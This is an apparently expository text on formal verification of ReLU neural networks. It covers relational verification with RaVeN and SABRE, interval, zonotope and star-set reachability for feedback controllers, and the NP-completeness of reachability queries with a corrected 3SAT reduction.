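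Qin and colleagues write the requirement as F(x, N(x)) ≤ 0 and instead use a relaxation to bound the largest value of F over the input set. Computing that maximum exactly is hard, so they introduce a variable z for the value of F and require only that the input, output and z lie in a convex set that contains all the true combinations. For an exponential function, they use the area between the curve and the straight line joining its end points. They also relax every ReLU, so finding the largest z is a convex problem. The property is proved if the largest z is below zero and remains undecided if it is positive. To look for real violations, they start from an input and repeatedly move it in the direction that increases F, a search that can disprove the property but can't prove it.

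A relaxation is necessary for the pendulum because E(f(x)) − E(x) adds the square of the predicted angular velocity and subtracts the square of the current one. The function is convex in one variable and concave in the other, so neither it nor its negative is convex. The same happens with most quadratic Lyapunov functions.

Mixed curvature can also occur without any coupling. In another example by Qin and colleagues, an image classifier may confuse a hamster with a mouse but should rarely confuse it with something very different. Each wrong label j has a distance dⱼ from the true one, and the average distance, weighted by the probabilities the network assigns, must not exceed ε. The probabilities are fractions with a common positive denominator. Multiplying by it turns the requirement into

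Σⱼ exp(yⱼ)·(dⱼ − ε) ≤ 0,

where yⱼ is the score for label j. The terms for distant labels are convex and those for close labels are concave.

### Comparing two runs of a network

Global robustness and monotonicity both compare two runs of a network, so both can use the joint network that Katz and colleagues built from two copies, with (x, x̂) as the input. Global robustness is violated when N(x) − N(x̂) > δ, and monotonicity when N(x) > N(x̂). All the constraints are linear, so any solver that accepts polytopes can run the query.

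Checking global robustness for an ACAS Xu network takes ten queries, half of which are redundant. Both inputs come from the same set, so swapping them turns a violation in one direction into a violation in the other.

Getting useful bounds is harder. If two inputs to the controller differ by at most 0.1, its outputs also differ by at most 0.1. But a solver that bounds the two copies of the controller separately gives only the range −0.5 to 1 for each output, which allows a difference of up to 1.5.

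*Input-Relational Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Banerjee, Xu and Singh, 2024) addresses this with RaVeN, a verifier that tracks the differences between runs through every layer. Let Δz be the difference between a neuron's weighted sums in the two runs, and Δa the difference between its outputs. ReLU never decreases and never rises faster than its input, so Δa always lies between 0 and Δz. This is enough to prove that the controller is monotone. If x > x̂, Δz is positive for the first neuron and negative for the second, so Δa₁ ≥ 0 and Δa₂ ≤ 0. The controller's outputs differ by Δa₁ − 0.5Δa₂, which cannot be negative.

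RaVeN can verify properties that involve any number of runs. It makes one copy of the network per run, bounds the neurons in each copy with an existing method, and bounds the differences between every pair of copies. It passes all these bounds as linear constraints to a mixed-integer solver, which solves linear programs where some variables must be whole numbers. Only the output condition uses whole-number variables, which keeps the search manageable. The method is sound but incomplete.

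Its main application is universal perturbations, where an attacker must add the same change to several inputs. Banerjee and colleagues give the example of a small network that should assign (14, 11) to class 1 and (11, 14) to class 2, where the attacker may change each coordinate by up to 6. Adding (−6, 6) makes the network misclassify the first input, and adding (6, 0) makes it misclassify the second. No single allowed change does both, because misclassifying the first input requires lowering the first coordinate by more than 5.5, while misclassifying the second requires the change in the first coordinate to exceed the change in the second by at least 3. A verifier that examines the inputs separately finds an attack on each, so it cannot prove that at least one of them is always classified correctly when both receive the same change.

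For one network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, RaVeN proved that at least 37 percent of the images keep their correct label under any shared perturbation of up to 8/255 per pixel. Two strong verifiers for single runs, MNBaB and α,β-CROWN, proved 25 and 16 percent respectively. Part of this gap arises because they check each image alone, which lets the attacker choose a different perturbation for each one. Removing the constraints that track differences between runs shows their benefit more clearly, since RaVeN's figure dropped to 15 percent without them.

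The monotonicity results were less one-sided. On networks trained on census data, a specialised verifier called Pasado did slightly better than RaVeN when the input range was narrow. When the range was wide, RaVeN verified 66 percent of the features that should be monotone, and Pasado verified 2 percent. For a ReLU network that predicts house prices, an older specialised method proved all 98 test cases, while difference tracking alone proved 95 or 96 in about a twelfth of the time.

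### Splitting on the sign of a difference

RaVeN loses precision when Δz can have either sign. If Δz ranges from −0.1 to 0.1, the possible pairs (Δz, Δa) form two triangles that meet at the origin. The smallest convex set containing both is a parallelogram. When Δz is zero, Δa must also be zero, but the parallelogram allows any value from −0.05 to 0.05.

*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removes this error by splitting the problem into two cases, Δz ≤ 0 and Δz ≥ 0. Each case needs only one of the triangles. The method, SABRE, first runs a linear program with RaVeN's constraints. If the bound on the output difference is within δ, the property holds. If not, SABRE evaluates the network on the pair of inputs that the program returns, and stops if the pair is a real counterexample. Otherwise it splits on one neuron's difference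 and repeats the procedure on both cases. To choose the neuron, it estimates how much each split would tighten the final bound, using the dual of the linear program (a second optimisation problem whose value bounds that of the first). The dual is a sum of terms, one for each neuron, so the estimates take little compute.

Most earlier branch-and-bound methods split on the phases of individual neurons. On a very small network, Fukuda and colleagues show that one such split leaves the output difference in [−0.15, 0.15], while one split on a difference instead narrows the range to [−0.067, 0.15].

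Splitting on differences does not make the method complete. For example, the controller's outputs differ by at most 0.12 whenever its inputs differ by at most 0.1, but SABRE's constraints allow Δa₁ = 0.1 and Δa₂ = −0.1 at the same time, which gives an output difference of 0.15. No real pair of inputs does this, because the first neuron's output changes only over positive inputs and the second's only over negative ones. In the branch where x ≥ x̂, both signs are already fixed, so the solver has nothing left to split. Splitting on the individual phases would prove the property.

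Fukuda and colleagues tested SABRE on 817 global robustness problems. SABRE runs RaVeN first and splits only if RaVeN fails, so the table counts the additional problems that each kind of splitting solved. They tried two ways of choosing which individual neuron to split, so the last column gives ranges.

| Networks | Problems | Solved by RaVeN alone | Added by SABRE | Added by splitting individual neurons |
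|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 230 | 42 | 67 | 9–12 |
| Digits, fully connected | 156 | 31 | 54 | 23–27 |
| Digits, convolutional | 156 | 23 | 27 | 6–8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 158 | 10 | 23 | 28–31 |
| Traffic signs | 117 | 9 | 33 | 23–24 |
| Total | 817 | 115 | 204 | 93–98 |

SABRE solved about twice as many additional problems as individual splitting, but SABRE and RaVeN together still solved only 319 of the 817 problems (39 percent) within time limits of 7 minutes to 2 hours. The choice of neuron matters a great deal, since SABRE solved 116 additional problems instead of 204 when it picked neurons at random.

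On CIFAR-10, individual splitting did better than SABRE, and the reason isn't clear. SABRE's disadvantage came from the smallest input distance, 1/256, where it added 5 problems and individual splitting added 16. At 3/256, SABRE was ahead by 8 to 4. Fukuda and colleagues suggest that small input distances leave little error for a split on differences to remove, and that the CIFAR-10 network has unusually many neurons whose phase the bounds cannot determine. The second suggestion fits poorly with another of their experiments, in which SABRE stayed ahead throughout as they perturbed more of the inputs and so increased the average number of undetermined neurons from 17 to 406. A method that splits on both differences and individual phases might do better than either, but they leave this to future work.

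How much of the input space a "global" proof covers depends on the benchmark. For ACAS Xu, the two inputs can come from anywhere in the operating range that the benchmark defines. For the digits and the CIFAR-10 photographs, both must lie within a radius of 2/256 to 12/256 around one chosen image, so a proof covers only pairs of slightly altered copies of that image.

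## What is lost when input and output sets are checked separately

Many tools compute only a set that contains all the outputs. A user can still test a coupled constraint with such a set by assuming that any input in P may occur with any output in the set. This separate-set check is simple and fast, and whatever it proves is true, but it often fails to prove requirements that hold, especially for feedback controllers.

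### How the check works

The check passes the input set through the network one layer at a time. For the controller, x lies between −1 and 1, so the two weighted sums, x and −x, also lie between −1 and 1. After ReLU, each neuron outputs a value between 0 and 1. The network's output is the first neuron's output minus half the second's, so it lies between 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 and 1 − 0 = 1. The check then tests whether [−0.5, 1] lies inside the safe set.

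If the requirement concerns only the output and the computed set is exact, this test correctly determines whether containment holds. The controller's computed set, [−0.5, 1], is exact. For most networks, the computed set is larger than the true one, so the test can fail even when the property holds, as in the earlier absolute-value example.

Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018), in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals*, give a small example of how interval arithmetic overestimates a network's output range. The network takes as input the distance x to an intruder, between 4 and 6, and its angle of approach y, between 1 and 5. One hidden neuron computes 2x + 3y, which lies between 11 and 27, and the other computes x + y, which lies between 5 and 11. The output is the first minus the second, or x + 2y, which lies between 6 and 16. Interval arithmetic instead subtracts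 the two neurons' ranges and gets 0 to 22, so it cannot prove that the output stays at or below 20. An output of 22 would need x = 6 and y = 5 in the first neuron but x = 4 and y = 1 in the second, which is impossible because both receive the same input. The error of treating such related quantities as independent is known as the dependency problem.

If the requirement is coupled, the separate-set check repeats the same error at the end. It passes only if every pair of an input from P and an output from the computed set meets the requirement, even though the network never produces most of these pairs. A more accurate output set removes some of the impossible pairs, but even the exact set leaves many.

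### The controller example in full

The next state, 1.5x − N(x), must stay in [−1, 1]. For positive x it is 1.5x − x = 0.5x, which is at most 0.5. For negative x it is 1.5x − 0.5x = x, which is at least −1. The true next states therefore fill [−1, 0.5], and the requirement holds.

The separate-set check uses only the bounds x ∈ [−1, 1] and N(x) ∈ [−0.5, 1]. From these, 1.5x − N(x) lies between −1.5 − 1 = −2.5 and 1.5 + 0.5 = 2. This range extends beyond [−1, 1], so the check is inconclusive. Reaching −2.5 would require an output of 1 at the state x = −1, but the output there is −0.5, and it equals 1 only at x = 1. The output set is already exact, so a better method of computing it would not help.

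Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023), in *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops*, call this the input-output approach and say it treats the controller as an adversary. The bound has to hold even if the controller's output at every state is the most harmful one in its range. *Neural Network Verification in Control* (2021) also attributes the conservatism of some earlier closed-loop methods to this assumption.

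How much the separate check loses depends on whether the controller pushes with or against the drift. If the next state were 1.5x + N(x), both terms would be lowest at x = −1 and highest at x = 1, and the separate bound of [−2, 2.5] would be exact. With 1.5x − N(x), the controller pushes against the drift and the two terms partly cancel, but the check does not account for the cancellation. Useful feedback controllers normally push against the drift, so the loss is largest in feedback control, where coupled requirements matter most.

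The error also grows with each step. To bound the state after two steps, the check starts from [−2.5, 2]. The outputs over this range are [−1.25, 2], so the next state lies between −3.75 − 2 = −5.75 and 3 + 1.25 = 4.25. The true range after two steps is [−1, 0.25]. In general, a range [−a, b] becomes [−1.5a − b, 1.5b + 0.5a], and the width grows by a factor of about 2.2 per step. After ten steps the computed range is several thousand wide, while the true state stays within [−1, 1].

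### Cutting the input into pieces

The usual remedy is to split the input set into pieces and run the check on each one. Inputs within a small piece differ little, so the check can pair an output only with inputs close to the one that produced it. In the steering example, splitting the range of angles in half narrows the output bound from [0, 22] to [2, 20], which is just enough to prove the limit of 20.

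Consider a piece of the controller's interval from l to l + w, where all the states are negative. The output lies between 0.5l and 0.5(l + w), so the lower bound on the next state is

1.5l − 0.5(l + w) = l − 0.5w.

The true minimum is l, so the bound is too low by half the width of the piece. Any finite cutting has a piece that starts at −1 and has some positive width w. On this piece the bound is −1 − 0.5w, which is below −1 however small w is, so no finite cutting proves the requirement.

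This is consistent with Wang and colleagues' theorem that if each input coordinate is cut into N equal parts, the excess width of the output bound is at most a constant divided by N. The excess can become arbitrarily small without reaching zero, so cutting is certain to prove a requirement only if it is met with some margin, and at x = −1 the controller has none.

If the target is loosened to [−1.1, 1.1], the piece at the left end needs −1 − 0.5w ≥ −1.1, so w can be at most 0.2. Ten pieces of this width are enough to prove the looser requirement. The highest bound on the positive side is 0.7, well below the limit of 1.1.

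The looser result, however, does not give the guarantee for all time that the original requirement gave. It shows only that a system starting in [−1, 1] will be in [−1.1, 0.7] one step later. Cutting this range into pieces of width 0.2 again gives a lower bound of −1.2 after the second step, and the bound falls by 0.1 with every further step. Starting from [−1.1, 1.1] doesn't help, because the controller leaves every negative state unchanged, so the requirement is just as tight at −1.1 as it was at −1.

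The other difficulty is the amount of computation. A grid with ten pieces per coordinate has 10ⁿ boxes in n dimensions, which is 100,000 for the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network and a million for a system with six state variables. Jafarpour and colleagues tested their own method on a line of vehicles with up to 200 state variables, where even two pieces per variable would give more than 10⁶⁰ boxes.

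A grid wastes much of this effort because most of the input set does not need such fine pieces. A tool that halves only the pieces on which the check fails needs six pieces for the controller with the target [−1.1, 1.1], and only the two closest to −1 are narrower than 0.2. In several dimensions, the tool must also choose which coordinate to cut. ReluVal, the tool of Wang and colleagues, bounds the derivative of the output with respect to each input, multiplies that bound by the width of the input's range, and cuts the input with the largest product. This reduced running time by up to 96 percent compared with cutting the inputs in a fixed order.

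Trapiello, Combastel and Zolghadri (2023), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes*, measured how close such a rule comes to the best possible choice. Their network computes the position of a robot arm from two joint angles, and one output must not exceed a given limit. For a limit of 1.2, their rule needed eight cuts, one more than the minimum. An exhaustive search found that no sequence of six cuts was enough and that only 18 of about 55,000 sequences of seven cuts were.

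Another option is to cut along the boundaries of the linear regions, as Girard-Satabin and colleagues do. For the controller this takes a single cut, at x = 0. But with separate input and output sets, the next state is bounded by [−1.5, 0.5] on the left piece and [−1, 1.5] on the right, so the requirement remains unproved even though the network is affine on both pieces. Region-by-region methods succeed because they also record how the output depends on the input. On the left piece they keep the formula N(x) = 0.5x, so the next state is 1.5x − 0.5x = x.

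### Sharing variables between input and output

A tool can keep such a record by describing the input and output with the same variables. Several set representations do this, and they differ mainly in how they treat a ReLU that is active for some inputs in the set and inactive for others.

ReluVal uses symbolic intervals, which bound each neuron below and above by linear formulas in the inputs. In the steering example, it keeps 2x + 3y and x + y and subtracts them to get x + 2y before inserting the ranges of x and y. If a neuron is always active, its formulas pass through ReLU unchanged, and if it is always inactive, they become zero. If it could be either, ReluVal replaces the lower formula with zero and, if the upper formula can be negative, replaces the upper formula with its largest value. Later layers then receive constants that no longer show how the neuron depends on the inputs.

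On the whole interval [−1, 1], both of the controller's neurons have an undetermined phase, so symbolic intervals give [−2.5, 2], the same as the separate check. Splitting the interval at zero fixes both phases, so the analysis can keep exact formulas in x. The next state is x on the left piece and 0.5x on the right, so the bound is exactly [−1, 0.5]. This proves the requirement with two pieces, which checking the sets separately could not do with any number of pieces.

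ReluVal also checks whether an output always rises or always falls with an input, because the output's extreme values then occur at the ends of the input's range. This check proves the controller's requirement without a cut, at least in exact arithmetic. The slope of N(x) lies between 0 and 1.5 whatever the phases are, so the slope of 1.5x − N(x) is never negative. The next state is therefore lowest at x = −1, where it is −1, and highest at x = 1, where it is 0.5.

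Zonotopes keep part of the link between input and output even when a phase is undetermined. A zonotope is the set of all points c + r₁s₁ + … + rₖsₖ, where c is the centre, the vectors rᵢ are the generators, and each variable sᵢ ranges from −1 to 1. Two zonotopes can share variables, which allows terms to cancel. If a quantity equals s₁, subtracting it from itself gives s₁ − s₁ = 0, whereas subtracting the interval [−1, 1] from itself gives [−2, 2]. Trapiello and colleagues base their method on this difference.

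For a ReLU with an undetermined phase, they enclose the bent line in the narrowest possible parallelogram, using a sloping line plus a new variable for the error. Applied to the controller with x = s₁, this gives

ReLU(x) = 0.25 + 0.5s₁ + 0.25s₂,

ReLU(−x) = 0.25 − 0.5s₁ + 0.25s₃,

N(x) = 0.125 + 0.75s₁ + 0.25s₂ − 0.125s₃,

where s₂ and s₃ are the new error variables. The next state is then

1.5x − N(x) = −0.125 + 0.75s₁ − 0.25s₂ + 0.125s₃,

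which lies between −1.25 and 1. The upper limit is proved, and the lower one is missed by 0.25. The output set of this zonotope is [−1, 1.25], which is wider than the exact set [−0.5, 1] that the separate check used. Even so, the bound on the next state is half as wide, because s₁ appears in both terms and partly cancels. For this requirement, the link is worth more than an exact output set.

The table compares the methods on the controller. The rows with a cut at zero repeat the cut at each step.

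| Method | Next state | State after two steps |
|---|---|---|
| True range | [−1, 0.5] | [−1, 0.25] |
| Separate sets, no cut | [−2.5, 2] | [−5.75, 4.25] |
| Separate sets, cut at zero | [−1.5, 1.5] | [−2.25, 2.25] |
| Zonotopes with shared variables, no cut | [−1.25, 1] | [−1.53, 1.06] |
| Symbolic intervals, cut at zero | [−1, 0.5] | [−1, 0.25] |

Star sets generalise zonotopes by letting the variables satisfy any list of linear inequalities, rather than requiring each to range independently from −1 to 1. *NNV* (Tran, Yang and colleagues, 2020) uses them in two ways. The exact method splits the star in two at each ReLU with an undetermined phase and adds the inequality for that phase to each half. The approximate method avoids splitting by enclosing the ReLU's bent line in a triangle, which fits more tightly than a parallelogram and is enough to prove the controller's requirement. This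 adds one variable and three inequalities per ReLU, according to *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (2020), and each precise bound requires solving a linear program.

### What the link gains in practice

Wang and colleagues measured this most clearly, by comparing symbolic intervals with plain interval arithmetic inside the same tool. Keeping the symbolic formulas reduced the error in the output bounds by about 86 percent. It also reduced the average number of successive cuts by up to 49 percent and the running time by 99.99 percent. Running time fell so much because each additional level of cutting can double the number of pieces. The requirements concerned only the outputs, so the gain comes entirely from tracking links between neurons inside the network.

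Tran and colleagues compared zonotopes and star sets on all 45 ACAS Xu networks. They used the property φ₃ described earlier and a similar one, φ₄, each of which holds on 42 of the networks.

| Method | φ₃ proved | Total time | φ₄ proved | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zonotopes | 2 | 3 s | 1 | 5 s |
| Approximate star sets | 29 | 52 s | 32 | 19 s |
| Exact star sets | 42 | 1,371 s | 42 | 470 s |

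(The paper defines UNSAT as "unsafe" but counts the networks marked UNSAT as proved safe, so the label must mean that the property holds.) Both representations link input and output through shared variables, so the table does not measure the value of that link. It does show that a link is of little use if the enclosure of each ReLU is too loose, since the errors of 300 neurons add up.

For closed loops, Trapiello and colleagues verified most of their test problems with zonotopes on an ordinary laptop without splitting the initial set. In one problem, where a network with three hidden layers of 100 neurons stabilises a mechanical oscillator, the tool tracked the system through 20,000 small time steps in about 1.5 seconds. For a double pendulum with a larger initial set, the method succeeded only after splitting that set into 20 pieces, and verification then took about 5 seconds in total. They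 did not run the same problems with separate sets, so these times show that keeping the input and output sets linked is practical, but not how much it tightens the bounds.

### Keeping the link from one step to the next

A tool can account for how the control input depends on the state within one step and still lose the relations among state variables between steps. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) treats the controller and the system as one computation, g(x) = f(x, π(x)), where π is the controller and f gives the next state. This lets the verifier account for the cancellation that the separate check misses. The verifier then returns a lower and an upper bound for each state variable. These bounds form a box, and the next step starts from that box. If position and speed always rise together, for example, the box still contains states with a high position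 and a low speed.

Trapiello and colleagues use a small example to show how precision can be lost over time. A controller holds the same output u for two steps, while the state changes from x to −x + u and then to −(−x + u) + u = x. If x and u both lie in [−1, 1], ordinary set arithmetic gives [−2, 2] after the first step and [−3, 3] after the second. With shared variables, u cancels and the second step gives [−1, 1].

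The same loss occurs when one tool analyses the network and another analyses the physical system. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) describes early methods that passed bounds on the network's output to an external reachability tool, and reports that large errors were common. Tran and colleagues write that the star sets in NNV preserve the relationship between states and control inputs, while Trapiello and colleagues and Jafarpour and colleagues list NNV among the tools that lose it. Both descriptions can be right, because NNV can use star sets throughout for linear systems but passes the sets to a separate tool, CORA, for nonlinear systems.

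Some recent methods use a single representation throughout. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) describes every state with a linear Taylor model (a linear formula in the initial state plus a bounded error) and never converts it to plain intervals between steps. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) computes sets of state pairs, so each starting state stays paired with the states it can lead to. It uses hybrid zonotopes, which can represent both phases of a ReLU exactly because they include variables that can only be −1 or 1.

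Keeping a record of which inputs lead to which outputs takes more computation as the number of time steps grows. In the hybrid zonotope method, the representation of an exact set grows in proportion to the number of ReLUs that could be either active or inactive, counted over all time steps. Replacing each of these ReLUs with a triangle relaxation avoids adding two-valued variables, but tends to make the sets too large to be useful. Trapiello and colleagues instead limit the number of variables, to 200 in their experiments, by merging the least important ones into a new, independent variable. The resulting set still contains every reachable state, but it loses the links that the merged variables recorded.

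Shared variables that enter only linearly also have a limit, because they produce convex sets and the true set of outputs often isn't convex. *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* (2022) therefore allows powers and products of the variables, which can describe curved sets. Trapiello and colleagues offer the same extension and show that a quadratic formula reduces the error variable of an undetermined ReLU to at most three eighths of its previous size. The added terms make the formulas longer and harder to bound.

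### When separate sets are the better choice

If a requirement concerns only the outputs, a user needs only the final output set and can discard the link between inputs and outputs once that set has been computed. The user can then check every such requirement for the same inputs against that one set. For example, property φ₅ of ACAS Xu takes four queries, but a tool that has computed the output set can test all four inequalities on it, along with any others the user thinks of later. The tool must compute a new set only if the network or the input set changes.

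The same output set can be used for several physical systems. Suppose an engineer uses the controller in a system that moves from x to 0.4x − 0.5N(x). The known output range of [−0.5, 1] puts the next state between −0.4 − 0.5 = −0.9 and 0.4 + 0.25 = 0.65, which proves the requirement in one line. This works because the system is stable enough by itself to tolerate the worst pairing of state and controller output. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) divides the state space into cells and uses a verification tool to find the controller's possible outputs in each one. These outputs depend only on the network, so an engineer who changes the model of the system could reuse them.

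A proof with separate sets also holds for any other controller whose outputs stay in the same range, including a retrained version of the network. It holds even if the controller acts on an outdated measurement, as long as the old state was also in P. In the original example, the true state may be −1 while the controller still uses a measurement of 1. It then outputs 1, and the next state is −1.5 − 1 = −2.5, which equals the bound that looked too pessimistic. A proof that relies on the link between x and N(x) applies only if the controller acts on the current state.

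If the separate check fails, however, the user learns only that the computed sets contain a bad pair, not whether the network can produce it or which input to try. With shared variables, the values that give a point in the output set also determine an input to test. If the sets are exact, this input is a real counterexample. *Global Optimization of Objective Functions Represented by ReLU Networks* (2020) describes how an exact method can trace a whole polytope of outputs back to the inputs that produce it. NNV's exact star method likewise returns the complete set of counterexamples, while its approximate method has to search for one by simulating random inputs.

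## Why the problem is NP-complete

A problem is NP-complete if it is in NP, meaning that every "yes" answer has a short proof, and is at least as hard as every other problem in NP. Reachability queries meet both conditions. The proof of the first uses linear programming, and the proof of the second encodes logic problems as networks.

### Guessing the phases

Sälzer and Lange first write the whole query as a list of conditions, with a variable for every input, neuron and output. The list contains the query's inequalities and one equation per neuron, such as h = ReLU(z), where z is the neuron's weighted sum. Its length is proportional to the size of the query, and only the ReLU equations are nonlinear.

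The next step is to guess the phase of every neuron. The guess is the short proof described earlier, and the answer to the query is yes if at least one possible guess passes the algorithm's check. The algorithm replaces h = ReLU(z) with h = z and z ≥ 0 for each active neuron, and with h = 0 and z ≤ 0 for each inactive one. All the constraints are then linear, so a single linear program decides whether the guess works.

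For the earlier query of whether the controller can output −0.4 or less, the guess that works makes the first neuron inactive and the second active. With a₁ and a₂ for their outputs and y for the network's output, the linear program is

−1 ≤ x ≤ 0, a₁ = 0, a₂ = −x, y = a₁ − 0.5a₂, y ≤ −0.4.

Any x from −1 to −0.8 solves it.

The same proof covers any activation function made of finitely many straight pieces, including functions with jumps. A step function that outputs 0 below zero and 1 at zero and above needs the strict inequality z < 0 for its first piece, which linear programs don't allow. Sälzer and Lange therefore add a slack variable to each strict inequality and accept a solution only if all the slacks are negative. ReLU doesn't need this because both of its pieces give zero at z = 0.

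The query may also contain an "or", in which case the guess includes which alternative holds. This adds only a few bits. Searching for a violation of property φ₆ of ACAS Xu is therefore still a single problem in NP, although a solver that accepts only "and" needs eight separate queries for it. Requirements that alternate between "for every" and "there exists" may be harder, and Sälzer and Lange leave their complexity open.

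### The gap in the original argument

Katz and colleagues used the input itself as the short proof, but Sälzer and Lange noticed that the original argument does not limit the input's length. If every suitable input had exponentially many digits, an algorithm could not read one in polynomial time.

In problems that look similar, a short query can have only very long solutions. Suppose a query could require its first input to be 1/2 and each later input to be the square of the one before. With 21 inputs, the query would fit on a few lines, but the last number in its only solution would have more than a million binary digits.

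ReLU networks cannot square a number, and the linear program shows why they avoid the problem. Once the phases are fixed, the suitable inputs and the matching neuron values form a polytope. At a corner of this polytope, enough of the inequalities hold with equality to determine every variable, so the corner solves a system of linear equations. Each coordinate is a ratio of two determinants, and the determinant of a matrix with short entries is not very long. For 100 equations in 100 variables with 16-bit integer coefficients, the numerator and the denominator each have fewer than 2,000 binary digits.

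If a suitable input exists, the polytope for its phases is not empty, so it has a corner. That corner contains a suitable input of polynomial length, so an input is a valid short proof. Sälzer and Lange state this as a corollary and note that the 2021 extended version of the Reluplex paper still lacked the argument.

### Coupled constraints

Sälzer and Lange define a query with separate conditions on the input and the output. They do not discuss coupled constraints, which link the two, but their proof covers linear ones unchanged. The linear program already has variables for the inputs and the outputs, so a condition such as a·x + b·N(x) ≤ d just adds one row.

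For example, to ask whether the controlled system can move to −0.9 or below, we replace y ≤ −0.4 in the program above with 1.5x − y ≤ −0.9. With the same phases, y is 0.5x, so any x from −1 to −0.9 is a solution. Coupled constraints can also compare two runs of a network, because two copies of a network form one larger network. An ordinary query is a coupled query with no coupled constraints, so allowing them cannot make the problem easier. Reachability with linear coupled constraints is therefore also NP-complete.

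The argument about corners does not apply to curved constraints, because the only solution to a query may be irrational. Suppose a network computes N(x) = x for inputs between 1 and 2, and a query requires x² − 2 ≤ 0 and 2/x − N(x) ≤ 0. Both functions are convex, so the query fits the form that Khedr and colleagues use. The first condition means that x is at most √2 and the second that it is at least √2, so the only solution is √2, which cannot be written as a fraction. Membership in NP would therefore need a different proof.

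### From logic to networks

The standard way to prove that a problem is hard is to show that a fast algorithm for it would also solve a problem already known to be hard. Sälzer and Lange, like Katz and colleagues before them, use 3SAT. A 3SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which joins three literals with "or", where a literal is a true-or-false variable or its negation. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. 3SAT is NP-complete, so a polynomial-time translation from formulas to reachability queries proves that answering the queries is at least as hard as every problem in NP.

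The formula used here as an example has two clauses:

(X₀ or X₁ or X₂) and (not X₀ or X₁ or not X₂).

The network gets one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Negation is 1 − x. A clause with literal values a, b and c becomes

1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c),

which is 0 if all three literals are 0, and 1 if at least one of them is 1. The ReLU is needed because a plain sum would count a clause with three true literals three times. Adding up all the clauses gives the number of true ones, so the query asks whether this number can equal the total.

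This works if every input is 0 or 1, but a network's inputs can be any real numbers. At 0.5, a variable and its negation both equal 0.5, so the three literals of any clause add up to 1.5 and the clause counts as true. Setting every input to 0.5 would therefore make every formula count as satisfied, including contradictory ones. The input constraints describe a convex set, so they cannot exclude 0.5 without also excluding 0 or 1, and the network has to rule out the values in between.

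### The broken gadget and its repair

Katz and colleagues added a small group of neurons, called a gadget, to each input. It computes

ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x + ε − 1)

for a small constant ε, and the query requires the result to lie between 0 and ε. They claimed that for x in [0, 1] this holds exactly when x is within ε of 0 or of 1. Sälzer and Lange show that the claim is false. At x = 2ε, both terms are zero, so the gadget accepts an input that it should reject. With ε = 0.1, it outputs 0.1 at x = 0, 0 at x = 0.5 and 0.1 at x = 1. All of these are within the permitted range, and so is its output at every other point of [0, 1].

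The gadget therefore excludes nothing, and the input with 0.5 everywhere passes all the checks. The flawed translation would turn every formula into a query whose answer is yes.

The repaired gadget is

ReLU(1/2 − x) + ReLU(x − 1/2) − 1/2,

and the query requires it to be exactly 0. The two ReLU terms add up to the distance between x and 1/2, which equals 1/2 only at x = 0 and x = 1. At x = 0.2, the gadget outputs −0.2, and at x = 2 it outputs 1. The new gadget is the old one with ε = 1/2, except that the query now demands the largest value on [0, 1] instead of accepting all of them. According to Sälzer and Lange, the 2021 version of the Reluplex paper also repaired this part of the proof, in a different way.

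### One hidden layer is enough

The construction so far has several layers and an output for every gadget. Sälzer and Lange then compress it into one hidden layer and one output. The compressed network adds up each input's distance from 1/2 and subtracts a penalty for every false clause. The input set is the box in which every input lies between 0 and 1, and the question is whether the output can equal n/2, where n is the number of variables.

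For the example, this network is

N(x) = |x₀ − 1/2| + |x₁ − 1/2| + |x₂ − 1/2| − ReLU(1 − x₀ − x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₀ − x₁ + x₂ − 1).

Each absolute value takes two ReLU neurons, so there are eight hidden neurons here and 2n + m in general. The last term comes from the second clause, whose literals have the values 1 − x₀, x₁ and 1 − x₂. With three variables, the target output is 3/2.

| Input (x₀, x₁, x₂) | Sum of distances | Penalty, first clause | Penalty, second clause | Output |
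|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 0) | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| (0, 0, 0) | 1.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| (1, 0, 1) | 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| (0.9, 1, 0) | 1.4 | 0 | 0 | 1.4 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first input reaches the target, so the formula is satisfiable, with X₁ true and the other two false. In general, the distances add up to at most n/2 inside the box, and they reach n/2 only if every input is 0 or 1. The penalties are never negative, so an output of n/2 requires a proper assignment with no false clause.

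Tolerating small errors does not make the query easier. If the three variables in each clause are different and no assignment satisfies the formula, the output is at most n/2 − 1 throughout the box. To prove this, round each input to the nearer of 0 and 1, and let D be the total distance the inputs move. Before rounding, the inputs' distances from 1/2 added up to n/2 − D. The rounded assignment makes some clause false, so that clause's literals are all 0 after rounding. Before rounding they added up to at most D, so the clause's penalty was at least 1 − D. The output was therefore at most n/2 − D − (1 − D) = n/2 − 1. A solver with an error of up to 0.4 could still tell n/2 from n/2 − 1, and so decide 3SAT.

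For the containment question, the safe outputs are those below n/2. The property holds exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable, which makes containment coNP-hard.

### Simple weights and sparse connections

Sälzer and Lange show that the problem remains NP-hard even when every weight and bias is −c, 0 or d, for any fixed positive rational numbers c and d. Compressing a network so that all its weights are −1, 0 or 1 therefore does not make verification easy in general. Their construction for these restricted weights has more layers, and some of its hidden neurons output their weighted sum without applying ReLU. With weights of −1, 0 and 1, two ReLU neurons can replace each of these neurons, because z = ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z).

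The problem remains NP-hard even if each ReLU neuron has only one incoming connection, provided the network can have many outputs. The construction keeps the neurons that measure each input's distance from 1/2, and moves the clauses into the output constraints. Each clause requires its three literals to add up to at least 1, which needs no ReLU.

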